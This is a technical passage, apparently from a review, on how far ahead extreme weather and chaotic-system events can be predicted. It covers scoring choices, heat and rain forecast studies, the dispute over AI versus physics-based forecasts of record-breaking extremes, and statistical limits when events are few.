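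Predictability depended strongly on what the forecaster could observe. If she knew only the previous peak of the jet, D was 0.36. If she also knew the peak before that, D fell to 0.03. If she instead knew the previous peak and the phase of the eddies, D was 0.005, because those two values determine the state of the system at a peak and make the next peak almost completely predictable. When Bódai added random forcing to the model, D for the same two values rose to 0.26.

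The effect of event size depended on how finely Bódai divided the system's states into bins. Large bins mix states that have different futures, but small bins contain too few past cases to estimate a frequency. With one fixed bin size, events exceeding higher thresholds were easier to predict at some lead times and harder at others. When he chose the best bin size for each threshold and lead time, events exceeding higher thresholds were generally easier to predict. The exception was the very highest thresholds in the randomly forced model, where he suspected a shortage of data. Some reports that extremes are less predictable may therefore reflect limited data or a poor choice of method rather than the system itself. Bódai thought his result might be typical of chaotic systems, but he did not claim it was universal.

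He also found that the finite-time Lyapunov exponents did not track D, which measures something different. If every member of an ensemble stays far above a threshold, the warning is certain even if the members have spread widely, but if they sit close to the threshold, a small spread is enough to make the outcome uncertain. Studies of error growth and of warnings can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same extremes without either being wrong.

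### Larger errors, but higher relative skill

Forecasts of how large an event will be add another reason for disagreement. In 2013 a group that included two of the same researchers examined the squared error of wind forecasts when the wind was strong. Sterk, Stephenson and colleagues (2013), in *On the predictability of extremes*, treated one ensemble member as the forecast and another as the outcome, which removes errors in the model from the comparison. They assumed that the two are related by a straight line with slope ρ and independent noise of constant size. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the wind speed, and m and v are its mean and variance among outcomes above a threshold u, the average squared error in those cases is

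$$(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2 + (1-\rho)^2(m-\mu)^2 + (1-\rho)^2 v.$$

The first term is ordinary noise, which does not depend on the threshold. The second arises because forecasts tend to fall back towards the mean, and it grows as the threshold moves further above the mean. The third depends on how much the extreme values differ from one another, so it can grow, shrink or stay the same.

The shape of the tail determines which of the last two terms dominates. If the tail has no upper limit, the sum of the two terms always rises once the threshold is high enough. If there is an upper limit, the error can fall at first, but it rises again as the threshold approaches the limit. For example, if the wind speed were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the sum of m's squared distance from the mean and v would fall from 0.083 with no threshold to 0.063 at a threshold of 0.25, then rise towards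 0.25.

Sterk and colleagues applied the split to 866 Met Office forecasts for London, each with 24 members and lead times from 3 to 54 hours. The error increased with the threshold because the second term grew faster than the third shrank. They found similar results at four other British locations. The highest threshold in the error comparison was the 90th percentile, only 6.1 metres per second, so the results cover fairly strong winds but not damaging ones. In strong winds, errors were larger 21 hours ahead (3 a.m.) than 33 hours ahead (3 p.m.). Average winds are lower at night, so the same threshold is further from the mean.

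These results concern the absolute error, but the error of a reference forecast also grows for extremes. A natural reference here is a forecast with ρ = 0, meaning a random draw from climatology. Dividing by its error gives

$$\text{relative skill} = 1 - \frac{(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2 + (1-\rho)^2 a}{\sigma^2 + a}, \qquad a = (m-\mu)^2 + v.$$

The author derived this step and its consequences, which apply only when the event occurred. With no threshold, a equals σ² and the relative skill is ρ. If the tail has no limit, a grows indefinitely as the threshold rises, and the relative skill approaches 1 − (1 − ρ)². The next table applies the formula to the Gaussian example three days ahead, where ρ = 0.55.

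| Outcomes included | Squared error of the forecast | Squared error of a random draw | Relative skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| Top 5% | 1.59 | 5.39 | 0.70 |
| Top 1% | 2.16 | 8.20 | 0.74 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.02 | 12.40 | 0.76 |

The forecast's error more than triples from the first row to the last, but the reference's error grows about sixfold. In this table, extremes are therefore harder to predict, but forecasts also add more value for them. Using the forecast mean and the climatological mean instead of random draws gives the same pattern, with relative skill rising from ρ² towards 1 − (1 − ρ²)².

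The rising skill is consistent with the falling twCRPS skill found earlier, because the last three rows leave out the days without an extreme. This exposes them to the forecaster's dilemma. For example, someone who predicted 2.67 every day would have a squared error of only 0.10 in the top 1% of cases. The relative skill measures how close an honest forecaster came when an extreme occurred, which is useful for planning a response, but not how reliably the forecast distinguishes dangerous days from safe ones.

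### Horizons of single events

Averages over many extreme events can hide large differences between them. In *Hierarchy of Extreme-Event Predictability in Turbulence Revealed by Machine Learning*, Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) measured how far ahead each of 211 extreme events could be predicted in a simulated two-dimensional turbulent flow. They counted the top 1% of values of enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid is rotating, as extreme. They trained a generative machine-learning model on simulations of the flow and used it to produce sets of possible futures from each starting state.

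They scored forecasts of each event's peak with the CRPS at increasing lead times. The horizon was the longest lead time at which the forecast still beat a climatological reference. Most events had a horizon of one to two Lyapunov times, but some could be predicted more than four Lyapunov times ahead. Ensembles from the original equations divided events into more and less predictable ones consistently with these results, so the learned model does not seem to have caused the differences.

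To find out where the long horizons came from, Yang and colleagues removed small structures from the starting states and repeated the forecasts. Removing structures smaller than about 0.25 of the domain's width changed the horizons little. When they removed structures up to about 0.3 of its width or more, the horizons broke down, beginning with those of the most predictable events. The long forecasts therefore depended on information in the large structures.

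They then examined the flow before each peak. Extremes typically followed the formation of a region of intense stretching surrounded by a group of three or four vortices. These groups lasted longer before highly predictable events than before the least predictable ones (p = 0.017). Yang and colleagues conclude that how long such structures last determines how far ahead an extreme can be predicted. The filtering experiment is good evidence that large structures matter, because the team changed the starting state and observed the effect. The evidence about the structures' lifetimes is weaker, since it comes from comparing two sets of only about 17 events each, and something else could have made the structures last longer and the events more predictable.

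The study scored only events that occurred, so it does not show how often a similar group of vortices formed without an extreme following. It used as its reference climatology's score for an outcome exactly at the extreme threshold, not at the event's actual peak. Climatology would have scored worse at a higher peak, so the reference is a stricter standard for larger events. The spread of horizons among the 211 events can't establish whether larger events have longer horizons.

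Forecasters could improve on an average forecast horizon if they could recognise the persistent structures in advance and give a longer horizon only when those structures were present.

### Noise can shift skill between lead times

A change in the system can improve short-range forecasts of extremes while making longer-range ones worse. In *Noise-Induced Predictability Redistribution Across Forecast Horizons of Extreme Events in Chaotic Dynamics*, Velichko and Pham (2026) added random noise to a chaotic system with three variables and tried to predict its rare large excursions. A machine-learning classifier used the last 15 time units of observations to predict whether an excursion would peak within a later window of the same length. They varied the gap between the observations and the window.

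The warnings were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no series, here warnings and events. In one long run without noise, the MCC fell from 0.64 with no gap to 0.37 with a gap of 5 and 0.17 with a gap of 15. Giving the classifier a longer history did not help, so the useful precursors were close to the event.

Velichko and Pham then compared ten pairs of runs with and without noise. Moderate noise raised the average MCC for gaps of 0 to 5 from 0.46 to 0.55. It also more than doubled the number of extreme events, from about 37 per run to 79, which gave the classifier more examples to learn from. When they trained every classifier on the same number of events, the MCC rose only from 0.44 to 0.46, which was not statistically significant. At the strongest noise level, training on equal numbers revealed a drop in the average MCC for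 longer gaps of 5 to 15, from 0.23 to 0.17, and the MCC fell in all ten pairs.

The MCC depends on the base rate as well as on the hit and false alarm rates, so the higher base rate with noise can raise it even if those two rates stay the same. Velichko and Pham's event counts imply that about 1.1% of forecast windows contained an event without noise and 2.4% with moderate noise. For a classifier with a constant hit rate of 50% and false alarm rate of 1%, this difference would raise the MCC from 0.42 to 0.51 (calculated for this report). Matching the training examples does not remove this effect, because the test data keep their different base rates. Even the small remaining gain is therefore weak evidence that noise made the events easier to predict.

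The loss at longer range is more convincing because it appeared despite a higher base rate, which would tend to raise the MCC. However, the evidence comes from only one system and one type of classifier. In that system, testing only short-range warnings would have made noise seem helpful, even though the longer-range forecasts, which gave people more time to act, had become worse.

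## Measured skill on extremes at increasing lead times

In theory, extremes can be predictable either further ahead or less far ahead than average conditions, and researchers have measured both. In parts of Europe, forecasts of unusually hot summer weather kept more skill into the third and fourth weeks than forecasts of ordinary summer temperatures. Forecasts of heavy rain lost skill within hours, faster than forecasts of light rain. Part of each result comes from how the researchers defined the events or scored the forecasts. All these measurements come from weather, where daily forecasts and long archives include enough extremes to assess skill.

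### European heat three and four weeks ahead

Wulff and Domeisen (2019), in *Higher Subseasonal Predictability of Extreme Hot European Summer Temperatures*, compared extremes and average conditions directly. They used hindcasts (model forecasts for past dates) for the summers of 1999 to 2010 from four systems, run by ECMWF and by the national weather agencies of Australia, China and the United States. They averaged temperatures over five days and over each of six European regions, because a forecast isn't expected to get one day's local weather right three weeks ahead.

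Hot extremes were the top 5% of temperatures, cold extremes the bottom 5%, and average events the middle 50%. Each system's thresholds came from its own past forecasts, so it predicted each kind of event about as often as it happened. Each ensemble member counted as a separate yes-or-no forecast and was scored with the extremal dependence index (EDI), which does not depend on how common the event is.

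ECMWF's system did best overall. In the first week, it predicted hot extremes better than average events in all six regions. This advantage lasted into the second week in four regions, into the third in three (Scandinavia, Western Europe, and Russia and Ukraine), and into the fourth in all of these except Scandinavia. The other systems also predicted hot extremes better than average events in Western Europe and in Russia and Ukraine, although some of the differences were small. For cold extremes, ECMWF's system had a significant advantage only in the Western Mediterranean and Eastern Europe, and this advantage disappeared during the second week.

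Skill at these lead times was weak even where it was significant. After the first week, the correlation between predicted and observed temperature patterns was below 0.4 for every system. Beyond four weeks, even ECMWF's system predicted no better than persistence, except in Eastern Europe.

### How the event definitions favour extremes

The Gaussian example shows that hot and average events are not being compared like for like. In the next table, a single forecast has the stated correlation with the outcome and predicts each event as often as it happens. The last column adds another kind of ordinary event, an outcome above the median. The author calculated all the values.

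| Correlation | EDI, top 5% | EDI, middle 50% | EDI, above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The forecast contains the same information across each row, but it appears much better at predicting the top 5% than the middle 50%. The middle band is harder to predict because it has two edges. When a forecast is slightly warmer than usual, the outcome is more likely to fall above the band and less likely to fall below it, and the two changes nearly cancel. At low correlations, the EDI for the middle band therefore shrinks with the square of the correlation, while the EDI for the top 5% shrinks roughly in proportion to the correlation.

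If the correlation falls as e^(−τ/5), where τ is the lead time in days, and the horizon is the lead time at which the EDI falls to 0.10, then the horizon is 10.1 days for the top 5% of outcomes and 4.4 days for the middle 50%. It is 11.1 days for outcomes above the median, so using these as the ordinary event instead of the middle 50% would reverse the ranking.

Wulff and Domeisen checked their result in two ways, but neither could detect this problem. First, they redefined extremes as the most extreme 10% or 2.5%, which made little difference. The same change makes little difference in the Gaussian example, because EDI hardly changes with rarity there. Second, they tried the odds ratio skill score, which rescales the odds ratio to lie between −1 and 1. At a correlation of 0.5, this score is 0.77 for the top 5% and 0.21 for the middle 50% (this report's calculation), so it also favours extremes.

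The event definitions can't explain the difference between hot and cold extremes, because each covers 5% of days at one end of the distribution and the two have identical scores in the Gaussian example. Cold extremes should have scored higher than average events for the same reason hot extremes did, but in most regions they did not. This suggests cold summer extremes were harder to predict than the Gaussian pattern implies, although the uncertainty is large when skill is so low.

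Wulff and Domeisen suggest that persistent weather patterns and dry soil made the heat more predictable. Once soil has dried out, it can no longer cool the air much through evaporation, so the heat reinforces itself. This feedback applies only to heat, which would help explain the difference, but Wulff and Domeisen did not test this explanation.

### Two summers supply much of the evidence

The hindcasts included the European heatwave of 2003 and the Russian heatwave of 2010. The summer of 2010 alone accounted for about two thirds of the hot extremes in Russia and Ukraine, and 2003 for about a quarter of those in Western Europe.

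ECMWF's advantage on hot extremes in Western Europe was significant into the fifth week, but when Wulff and Domeisen left out the summer of 2003, it was no longer clear after 10 days. Without 2010, skill on hot extremes in Russia and Ukraine fell as fast as skill on average events during the first week, and the two were no longer significantly different by the end of the second week. Even these comparisons may be less certain than they look, because the formula for the error bars counts every day as separate evidence, although a heatwave that lasts for weeks is closer to a single event.

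With 2010 included, a persistence forecast, which assumes that the current temperature anomaly will continue, predicted Russian hot extremes about as well as the models did three or four weeks ahead. Without 2010, it lost all its skill within the first week. Much of the models' long-range skill may therefore have come from predicting that an existing heatwave would last. Such forecasts can help a hospital plan its staffing, but they don't provide a warning before the heat begins.

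*Predictability of onset, duration, and intensity of hot temperature events* (Pyrina and Domeisen, 2022) evaluated ECMWF hindcasts for 1998–2017 at lead times of 7 to 21 days. The model predicted the onset and intensity of hot events better at shorter lead times, but its errors in their duration were smaller at longer ones. It overestimated the duration of hot extremes and underestimated their intensity in every region and at every lead time. Overall, its errors in duration and intensity were larger for hotter events. A model can thus be better at predicting that an extreme will occur than at predicting an ordinary day, but make larger errors in the extreme's severity.

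Longer records support the asymmetry between hot and cold extremes. Wulff and Domeisen had already found that their main conclusions held for ECMWF over 20 summers. *Subseasonal prediction of average vs extreme European land temperatures in S2S hindcasts* (Wulff and Domeisen, 2020) reported that cold extremes were predicted better than hot ones in winter, though their advantage over average events was smaller than that of hot extremes in summer. A single horizon for "temperature extremes" would therefore hide differences between seasons and between hot and cold extremes. The most severe and persistent events again contributed much of the skill.

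These studies compare skill on extremes with skill on average events, so they do not show whether a probability forecast beats climatology. Wu, Büeler and colleagues (2026), in *Subseasonal predictability of compound heat and drought events in Europe*, tested forecasts against climatology using an 11-member ECMWF ensemble and 20 summers of hindcasts. They defined heat as the top 10% of monthly average temperatures and drought as the bottom 10% of monthly rainfall. The forecasts' Brier skill was highest for heat and was positive and significant across most of Europe.

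Wu and colleagues averaged the first four weeks of each forecast into one value because a monthly average is easier to predict and useful for planning. A good first week could produce positive skill for the whole month even if the fourth week had none, so the result doesn't show how far ahead the forecasts had skill.

Wu and colleagues also looked at heat and drought together. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 1% of the monthly windows, but in parts of Central and Southeastern Europe and Russia they coincided two to three times as often. Wu and colleagues calculated that this link contributed up to 10% to the forecast skill, by comparing skill measured against the real joint frequency with skill measured against the 1% expected by chance. The forecast is the same in both cases, so the difference measures how much easier it is to beat a reference that ignores the link. Skill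 on the combined event could be lower than on drought alone where ECMWF's model represented the interaction between soil and air poorly.

### Heavy rain loses skill faster

The result for rain is the opposite, over much shorter lead times. In *Event-Aware Spatiotemporal Precipitation Forecasting with Geographic Context and Physics-Guided Regularization*, Hong, Wang and Abdulah (2026) trained a neural network to predict hourly rain over South, Southeast and East Asia. They trained it on the 2020 and 2021 rainy seasons and tested it on the 2023 season, using the ERA5 reconstruction as the truth. One version predicted four hours ahead and another eight. The next table gives each version's threat score, averaged over all the hours it predicted.

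| Hourly rain of at least | Hours 1–4 | Hours 1–8 | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.43 | 0.35 | 80% |
| 4 mm | 0.29 | 0.20 | 68% |
| 8 mm | 0.30 | 0.18 | 61% |

Over the first four hours, the model predicted the heaviest rain about as well as moderate rain. When the forecasts covered eight hours, its score for the heaviest rain fell more than its score for moderate rain. The four-hour version used six hours of past weather and the eight-hour version used eight, so lead time was not the only difference between them.

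A second experiment avoids that problem by following one forecasting system from hour to hour. Hong and colleagues divided the region into 16 smaller areas and averaged the results across them. Between the fifth and the eighth hour, the threat score fell from 0.10 to 0.06 for moderate rain (at least 4 mm) and from 0.06 to 0.03 for heavy rain (at least 8 mm). Based on unrounded scores, the eighth-hour score was 58% of the fifth-hour score for moderate rain and 45% for heavy rain. Scores varied greatly between areas, and by the eighth hour their standard deviation was nearly as large as the average score or larger.

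The threat score tends to fall for rarer events anyway, so Hong and colleagues also report the Heidke skill score, which measures how much the share of correct forecasts improves on chance. The model kept 60% and 45% of this score. But correcting for chance does not remove the effect of rarity. Suppose the correlation in the Gaussian example falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and warnings are as frequent as events. The Heidke score then keeps 48% of its value for a one-in-twenty event and 38% for a one-in-a-hundred event, while EDI keeps 58% and 59% (the author's calculation). Part of the faster loss for heavy rain could therefore come from the score. Rescoring the same forecasts with a suitable index would show how much.

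Hong and colleagues tried to improve forecasts for the later hours by penalizing those that predicted much less rain than the available moisture seemed to support. In one of the smaller areas, this raised the share of heavy-rain cases that the model caught over eight hours from 8% to 11%, but the share of its heavy-rain warnings that were false also rose, from 51% to 64%.

*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* uses proper scores and rain gauge measurements to compare two models on 973 days of forecasts for the contiguous United States between January 2022 and August 2024. HRRR is a physics-based model with grid points 3 km apart, and GraphCast-GFS is a version of the AI model GraphCast with much coarser spacing. The extremes were six-hour rainfall totals above the 99th percentile.

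When the ensembles drew on similar-sized areas of grid points, HRRR had the better CRPS at every lead time up to 48 hours. On the threshold-weighted version (twCRPS), it scored better only at short lead times. Above the 99.9th percentile, it was significantly better only at six hours, and only for the larger of the two areas. HRRR's better average score at 48 hours therefore did not mean a better forecast of extreme rain.

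These results show when one model stops beating another, but they don't show how far ahead either is useful. They also depend on ensemble size. In the smaller area, GraphCast-GFS supplied one value and HRRR supplied 63. The scoring method treated each set as the finished forecast and did not correct for its size, which should favour HRRR. HRRR's advantage on extremes still disappeared at longer lead times.

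### The dispute over record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so they might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in that period. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the study examined forecasts of later weather that broke local heat, cold and wind records from 1979–2017. Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, underestimated both how often records fell and by how much, compared with ECMWF's physics-based HRES. Their errors grew with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty extrapolating to unprecedented conditions.

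Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute this conclusion, as do Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. Both groups argue that the comparison was unfair because measuring errors only on days when a record was broken favours more extreme forecasts, and the AI forecasts are smoothed towards the mean while HRES is not.

Wessel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMWF's own forecasts. On days with record heat, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases, and its errors were much smaller. Both forecasts come from the same physics-based system, so the smaller errors do not show that HRES had better information about records.

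*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which Zhang also co-authored, reaches a more qualified conclusion than the original study. It compares HRES with three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, on forecasts made one to ten days ahead of records broken in 2022. HRES tended to do best when the evaluation covered only observed extremes, but the AI models generally did better on scores that covered all days and emphasised high or low thresholds. These scores penalised the AI models mostly for misses and HRES mostly for false alarms.

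The choice of score therefore determines whether misses or false alarms count for more. An average error over observed records excludes false alarms. The threshold-weighted squared error used in the same study penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides. Someone trying to prevent a disaster would usually want misses to be penalized more than false alarms.

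The differences came mainly from miscalibration rather than discrimination. Using their potential score, Biegert and colleagues had similarly found that the AI forecasts generally contained more information about extremes than HRES did.

The narrower finding by Zhang and colleagues therefore stands, and anyone who waits for one of these single-valued AI forecasts to exceed a record will get too few warnings. The evidence is stronger for wind than for temperature. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records at every lead time, whichever dataset they used as the truth. However, this comparison also covered only days when a record was broken.

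### Ensembles on records up to ten days ahead

A fairer test compares AI ensembles with a physics-based ensemble, because both give probabilities. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times of 2, 5, 7 and 10 days. They defined records for each place and calendar month from ERA5 data for 1979–2021. To study more extreme cases, they also moved the threshold beyond the record by up to two standard deviations of that month's highs or lows across years.

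The next table shows how much the AI ensembles improved the twCRPS, relative to ECMWF's ensemble. Each range covers the four AI systems.

| Threshold | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, at the old record | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| Heat, two standard deviations beyond it | 55–62% | 26–46% |
| Cold, at the old record | 34–41% | 9–17% |

For cold records at the deeper threshold, the AI systems scored 20–42% better than ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead, but U-Cast was slightly worse than the ensemble at ten days. The wind results were more mixed. Three systems scored 16–19% better than ECMWF's ensemble at the old record two days ahead, but two of them were about 5% worse at the deeper threshold by day ten. The fourth, GenCast-mini, was 29% worse than the ensemble two days ahead and remained worse at longer lead times. It is a reduced version of a larger model, so its results may not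 apply to the full one.

Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts only of heat, from 12 to 120 hours ahead, but on a finer grid. For temperatures above the 99th percentile, two AI ensembles improved on ECMWF's scores by about 30% at 12 hours and by 14–18% at 120 hours. For heat records three days ahead, the ensembles improved the Brier score by 21% and 24%.

ECMWF's ensemble also missed 39–45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, meaning that the temperature was higher than any member predicted. The two AI ensembles missed 9–21%. Even an ideal ensemble would miss some, because looking only at records selects days that turned out unusually hot. But a simple statistical correction, fitted to ECMWF's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced its misses in 2022 to 9–16%, so most of them reflect poor calibration more than a lack of information. The corrected ensemble predicted records too often,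 however, and the AI ensembles still had better scores.

Forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did not always improve at shorter lead times. Four and a half days before London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, all the models gave similar forecasts for the city. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, the spread of ECMWF's ensemble had narrowed and every member was too cool, while the AI ensembles still gave the observed temperature a substantial probability.

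### Few deep records, and gains on days without one

Very few events pass the most extreme thresholds. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, only 28 heat cases, 203 cold cases and 200 wind cases in 2022 broke the old record by more than two standard deviations. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave or storm. The 55–62% improvement for heat is therefore very little direct evidence of how well the models predicted heat this extreme.

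Most of the improvement in twCRPS came from days without a deep record, which the score also counts. Van Velthoven and colleagues split the twCRPS into a part from cases beyond the threshold and a part from all other cases. For U-Cast, about 98% of the improvement at the deeper heat threshold came from the other cases. The remaining three AI systems did worse than ECMWF's ensemble on the 28 events, but improved enough on the other cases to score better overall.

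WeatherNext 2, one of the AI systems in both studies, got about 99% of its improvement on heat from cases without a record when the threshold was the old record, which many more cases exceeded. The other three systems got 54–58% of theirs from such cases. In two-day forecasts of cold, all four systems did better on the deep records that occurred, and WeatherNext 2 roughly halved ECMWF's average score on them, from 0.74 to 0.38 °C.

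All four AI ensembles scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on deep heat records, but ECMWF's was an easy baseline to beat. Two days ahead, its probabilities added up to 8.3 times the number of records that occurred. Two of the AI ensembles also predicted too many, more than twice the number that occurred, and the other two predicted only about two thirds of it.

The two studies found errors in opposite directions for ECMWF. Wessel and colleagues found that records happened 1.5 times as often as ECMWF's ensemble predicted three days ahead. They counted any value above the old record, while the factor of 8.3 applies only to the deepest cases. They also checked the forecasts against a different dataset, which can change which events count as records.

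Wessel and colleagues took the starting state of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast as the truth, while Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5. Both datasets combine observations with a weather model, but they often differ on extremes. On the finer grid, ERA5 contained 622,799 record heat cases in 2022 and the forecast starting states contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

This disagreement affected the rankings. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to ECMWF's dataset, three of their four AI ensembles generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at the threshold set by the old heat record, but mostly regained their advantage at more extreme thresholds. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their lead, and ECMWF's ensemble predicted records better at midnight Greenwich time. They therefore also checked the forecasts against data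 from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI ensembles were ahead again. Station data are more convincing because neither AI model trained on them directly, although both of the other datasets incorporate them. Even so, 50–52% of station records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's.

### Why beating another model does not give a horizon

All the percentages for AI ensembles on records measure improvement over ECMWF's forecasts. If two models have skills s_A and s_B against climatology, the skill of A relative to B is

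$$\frac{s_A - s_B}{1 - s_B}.$$

A relative skill of 10% could therefore mean that the two models have skills of 0.55 and 0.50 against climatology, or 0.10 and 0, or −0.08 and −0.20. In the last case, a user would do better to use climatology than either model.

A forecast can even have high relative skill without predicting any records. Suppose ten records fall during a year, and a model forecasts a record with certainty 83 times, including all ten. Its 73 false alarms give it a total Brier score of 73. A second forecast that gives every case a probability of zero has a total of only 10, so its skill relative to the first is 86%. Its skill relative to climatology is slightly below zero. The AI ensembles were more informative than this, but their scores can't show how informative, because they were measured against an ensemble that greatly overpredicted deep heat records.

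Relative skill can also rise with lead time, as skill relative to persistence did in the Gaussian example. When forecasts were scored against weather station observations, WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's Brier score for heat records by 10% at 72 hours and by 19% at 84 hours. Time of day may explain some of this increase, because the 72-hour forecasts were for midnight Greenwich time and the 84-hour forecasts were for noon, and the AI models' advantage over ECMWF was generally greater by day.

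Van Velthoven and colleagues state that their results do not establish skill relative to climatology or value for any particular decision. Estimating how far ahead record-breaking events can be predicted would require a climatology that extends beyond its own archive, and neither study fitted one.

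## Estimating a tail horizon from few events

Even with a suitable climatology, there are often too few events to estimate a tail horizon well. Ten years of daily forecasts for one place contain about 36 one-in-a-hundred-day events, and many of them belong to the same few heatwaves or storms. A year of forecasts for the world's land contained only 28 cases of the most extreme heat records.

### The procedure

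1. Fix the event, the reference forecast, the score and the cut-off before seeing any results. Hewson's deterministic limit fixes the event and the cut-off in this way.
2. Score the model on a period that played no part in building it. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, trained an AI weather ensemble on data ending in the mid-2010s, tuned it on 2018, and tested it on 2020 and the summer of 2023.
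3. At every lead time, calculate the score for a series of rising thresholds, such as the top 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. The lower thresholds have more events, so they show more clearly how skill changes with rarity.
4. Resample whole episodes, such as entire heatwaves, to find out how much the results would vary between archives of the same length.
5. Report the horizon as an interval.
6. Compare the results with a null model in which one correlation between forecast and outcome applies at every threshold.

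Choosing a test period for its heat provides more hot days to score, but it also favours models that predict too much heat. Mahesh and colleagues, for example, chose the summer of 2023 because it was the hottest on record at the time.

### How scarcity shortens the apparent horizon

Wulff and Domeisen treated skill as significant when the extremal dependence index (EDI) was more than two standard errors from zero. They took the standard error from Ferro and Stephenson:

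$$s = \frac{2\left|\ln F + \frac{H \ln H}{1-H}\right|}{H(\ln F + \ln H)^2}\sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{np}}.$$

Here n is the number of days, so np is the number of events. The formula suits recalibrated warnings because it assumes that every extra hit also removes a false alarm (the author's own derivation). With H = 0.13 and F = 0.009, close to the values in the Gaussian example at ρ = 0.5, the EDI is 0.40. Its standard error is 0.18 for 10 events and 0.06 for 100.

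Some analysts define the horizon as the lead time at which skill stops being statistically significant. The next table shows this horizon for the Gaussian example with ρ = e^(−τ/5), assuming the estimated index equals its true value. The last column gives an approximate 95% interval for a horizon defined by a fixed EDI cut-off of 0.10. All values are the author's calculations.

| Days in archive | One-in-a-hundred events | Significance horizon, rare event | Significance horizon, above the median | Interval for the rare event's horizon at EDI 0.10 |
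|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.8 days | 9.9 days | 3.0 days to no limit |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8.0 days | 15.6 days | 5.9 days to no limit |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 12.8 days | 21.3 days | 8.2 to 15.2 days |

The rare event's significance horizon more than triples across the rows, although the forecasts are equally good in every row. Someone with only 1,000 days of data might conclude that the rare event's horizon is six days shorter than that of ordinary conditions. At the fixed cut-off, the true horizons are 10.2 days for the rare event and 11.1 days for ordinary conditions, so most of the six-day gap comes from having only 10 rare events but 500 ordinary ones.

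With a fixed cut-off, the uncertainty widens the interval around the horizon instead of shifting the horizon. With fewer than about 480 events, the interval has no upper limit, because an estimated EDI of 0.10 would be compatible with a true EDI of zero.

The formula is unreliable for very small samples. With 10 events and a hit rate of 13%, the expected number of hits is 1.3, and about a quarter of such archives would contain no hits. The EDI would then be −1, its worst possible value, even though the forecast has some skill.

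### Resampling whole episodes

The standard error is also correct only if the events are independent. When they are not, the usual remedy is to treat exceedances within a chosen number of days of each other as one cluster, as Süveges and Davison (2010) describe in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*. In one of their simulated series, clusters of extremes averaged 3.3 events. If a forecast catches or misses each cluster as a whole, 100 exceedances contain only as much information as 30 independent events, and the standard error in the example rises from 0.06 to 0.10.

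The result depends on how large a gap must be to separate two clusters. Süveges and Davison developed a test for whether the chosen gap and threshold fit the data. It works well with 80 or more exceedances, but with fewer it can fail to detect a poor fit.

A bootstrap avoids the formula. The analyst divides the archive into episodes and quiet stretches, draws from them at random with replacement until she has an archive of the original length, and estimates the horizon from it. She repeats this perhaps a thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons. She must keep each episode's forecasts for all lead times together because they share the same outcome.

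Resampling can't add a kind of event that the archive lacks. It also works poorly when one episode dominates, as the 2010 heatwave did in Russia. About 37% of resampled archives leave out a given episode, so the horizons may split into two groups, with and without it. Reporting both groups is then more informative than reporting a single interval.

### A null model with one correlation

Because a short tail horizon needs no special cause, an analyst has to know what tail skill to expect if extremes are not special.

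To find out, she can replace the forecasts and outcomes with their ranks, convert the ranks to values from a normal distribution, and calculate the correlation between the two at each lead time. The earlier formulas then give the expected score at every threshold. She can then simulate archives with the same correlation and clustering to see how much the scores would vary by chance.

For example, if the correlation over all days is 0.5, the null model predicts an EDI of 0.40 for the one-in-a-hundred event. If extremes were only as predictable as a correlation of 0.3 implies, the EDI would be 0.23. With 100 independent events, the difference is nearly three standard errors, but with 10 it is less than one. A test on a small archive may therefore fail to reject the null model even when extremes are less predictable than the model implies.

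### Limits from ensemble size and event count

Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. About 99.5% of 50-member ensembles would contain no member with the event, and an ensemble with one such member would put the probability at 2%, which is 200 times too high. An ensemble needs about 30,000 members to have a 95% chance of including the event at least once, and about 250,000 to estimate its probability with a relative standard error of 20%.

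A share of zero also makes the error infinite when scored on a logarithmic scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scores that stay finite in this case and can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

The number of real outcomes sets a separate limit. If an event with probability p does not occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on p solves

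$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the event's probability per trial, the analyst needs about 30,000 trials without the event, or 82 years if each day is an independent trial. If weather persists so that an independent trial takes five days, she needs about 410 years. If the event occurs once during the test, she needs about 47,000 trials.

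A system that only just meets the limit is also unlikely to pass such a test. If its true event probability is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an event. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

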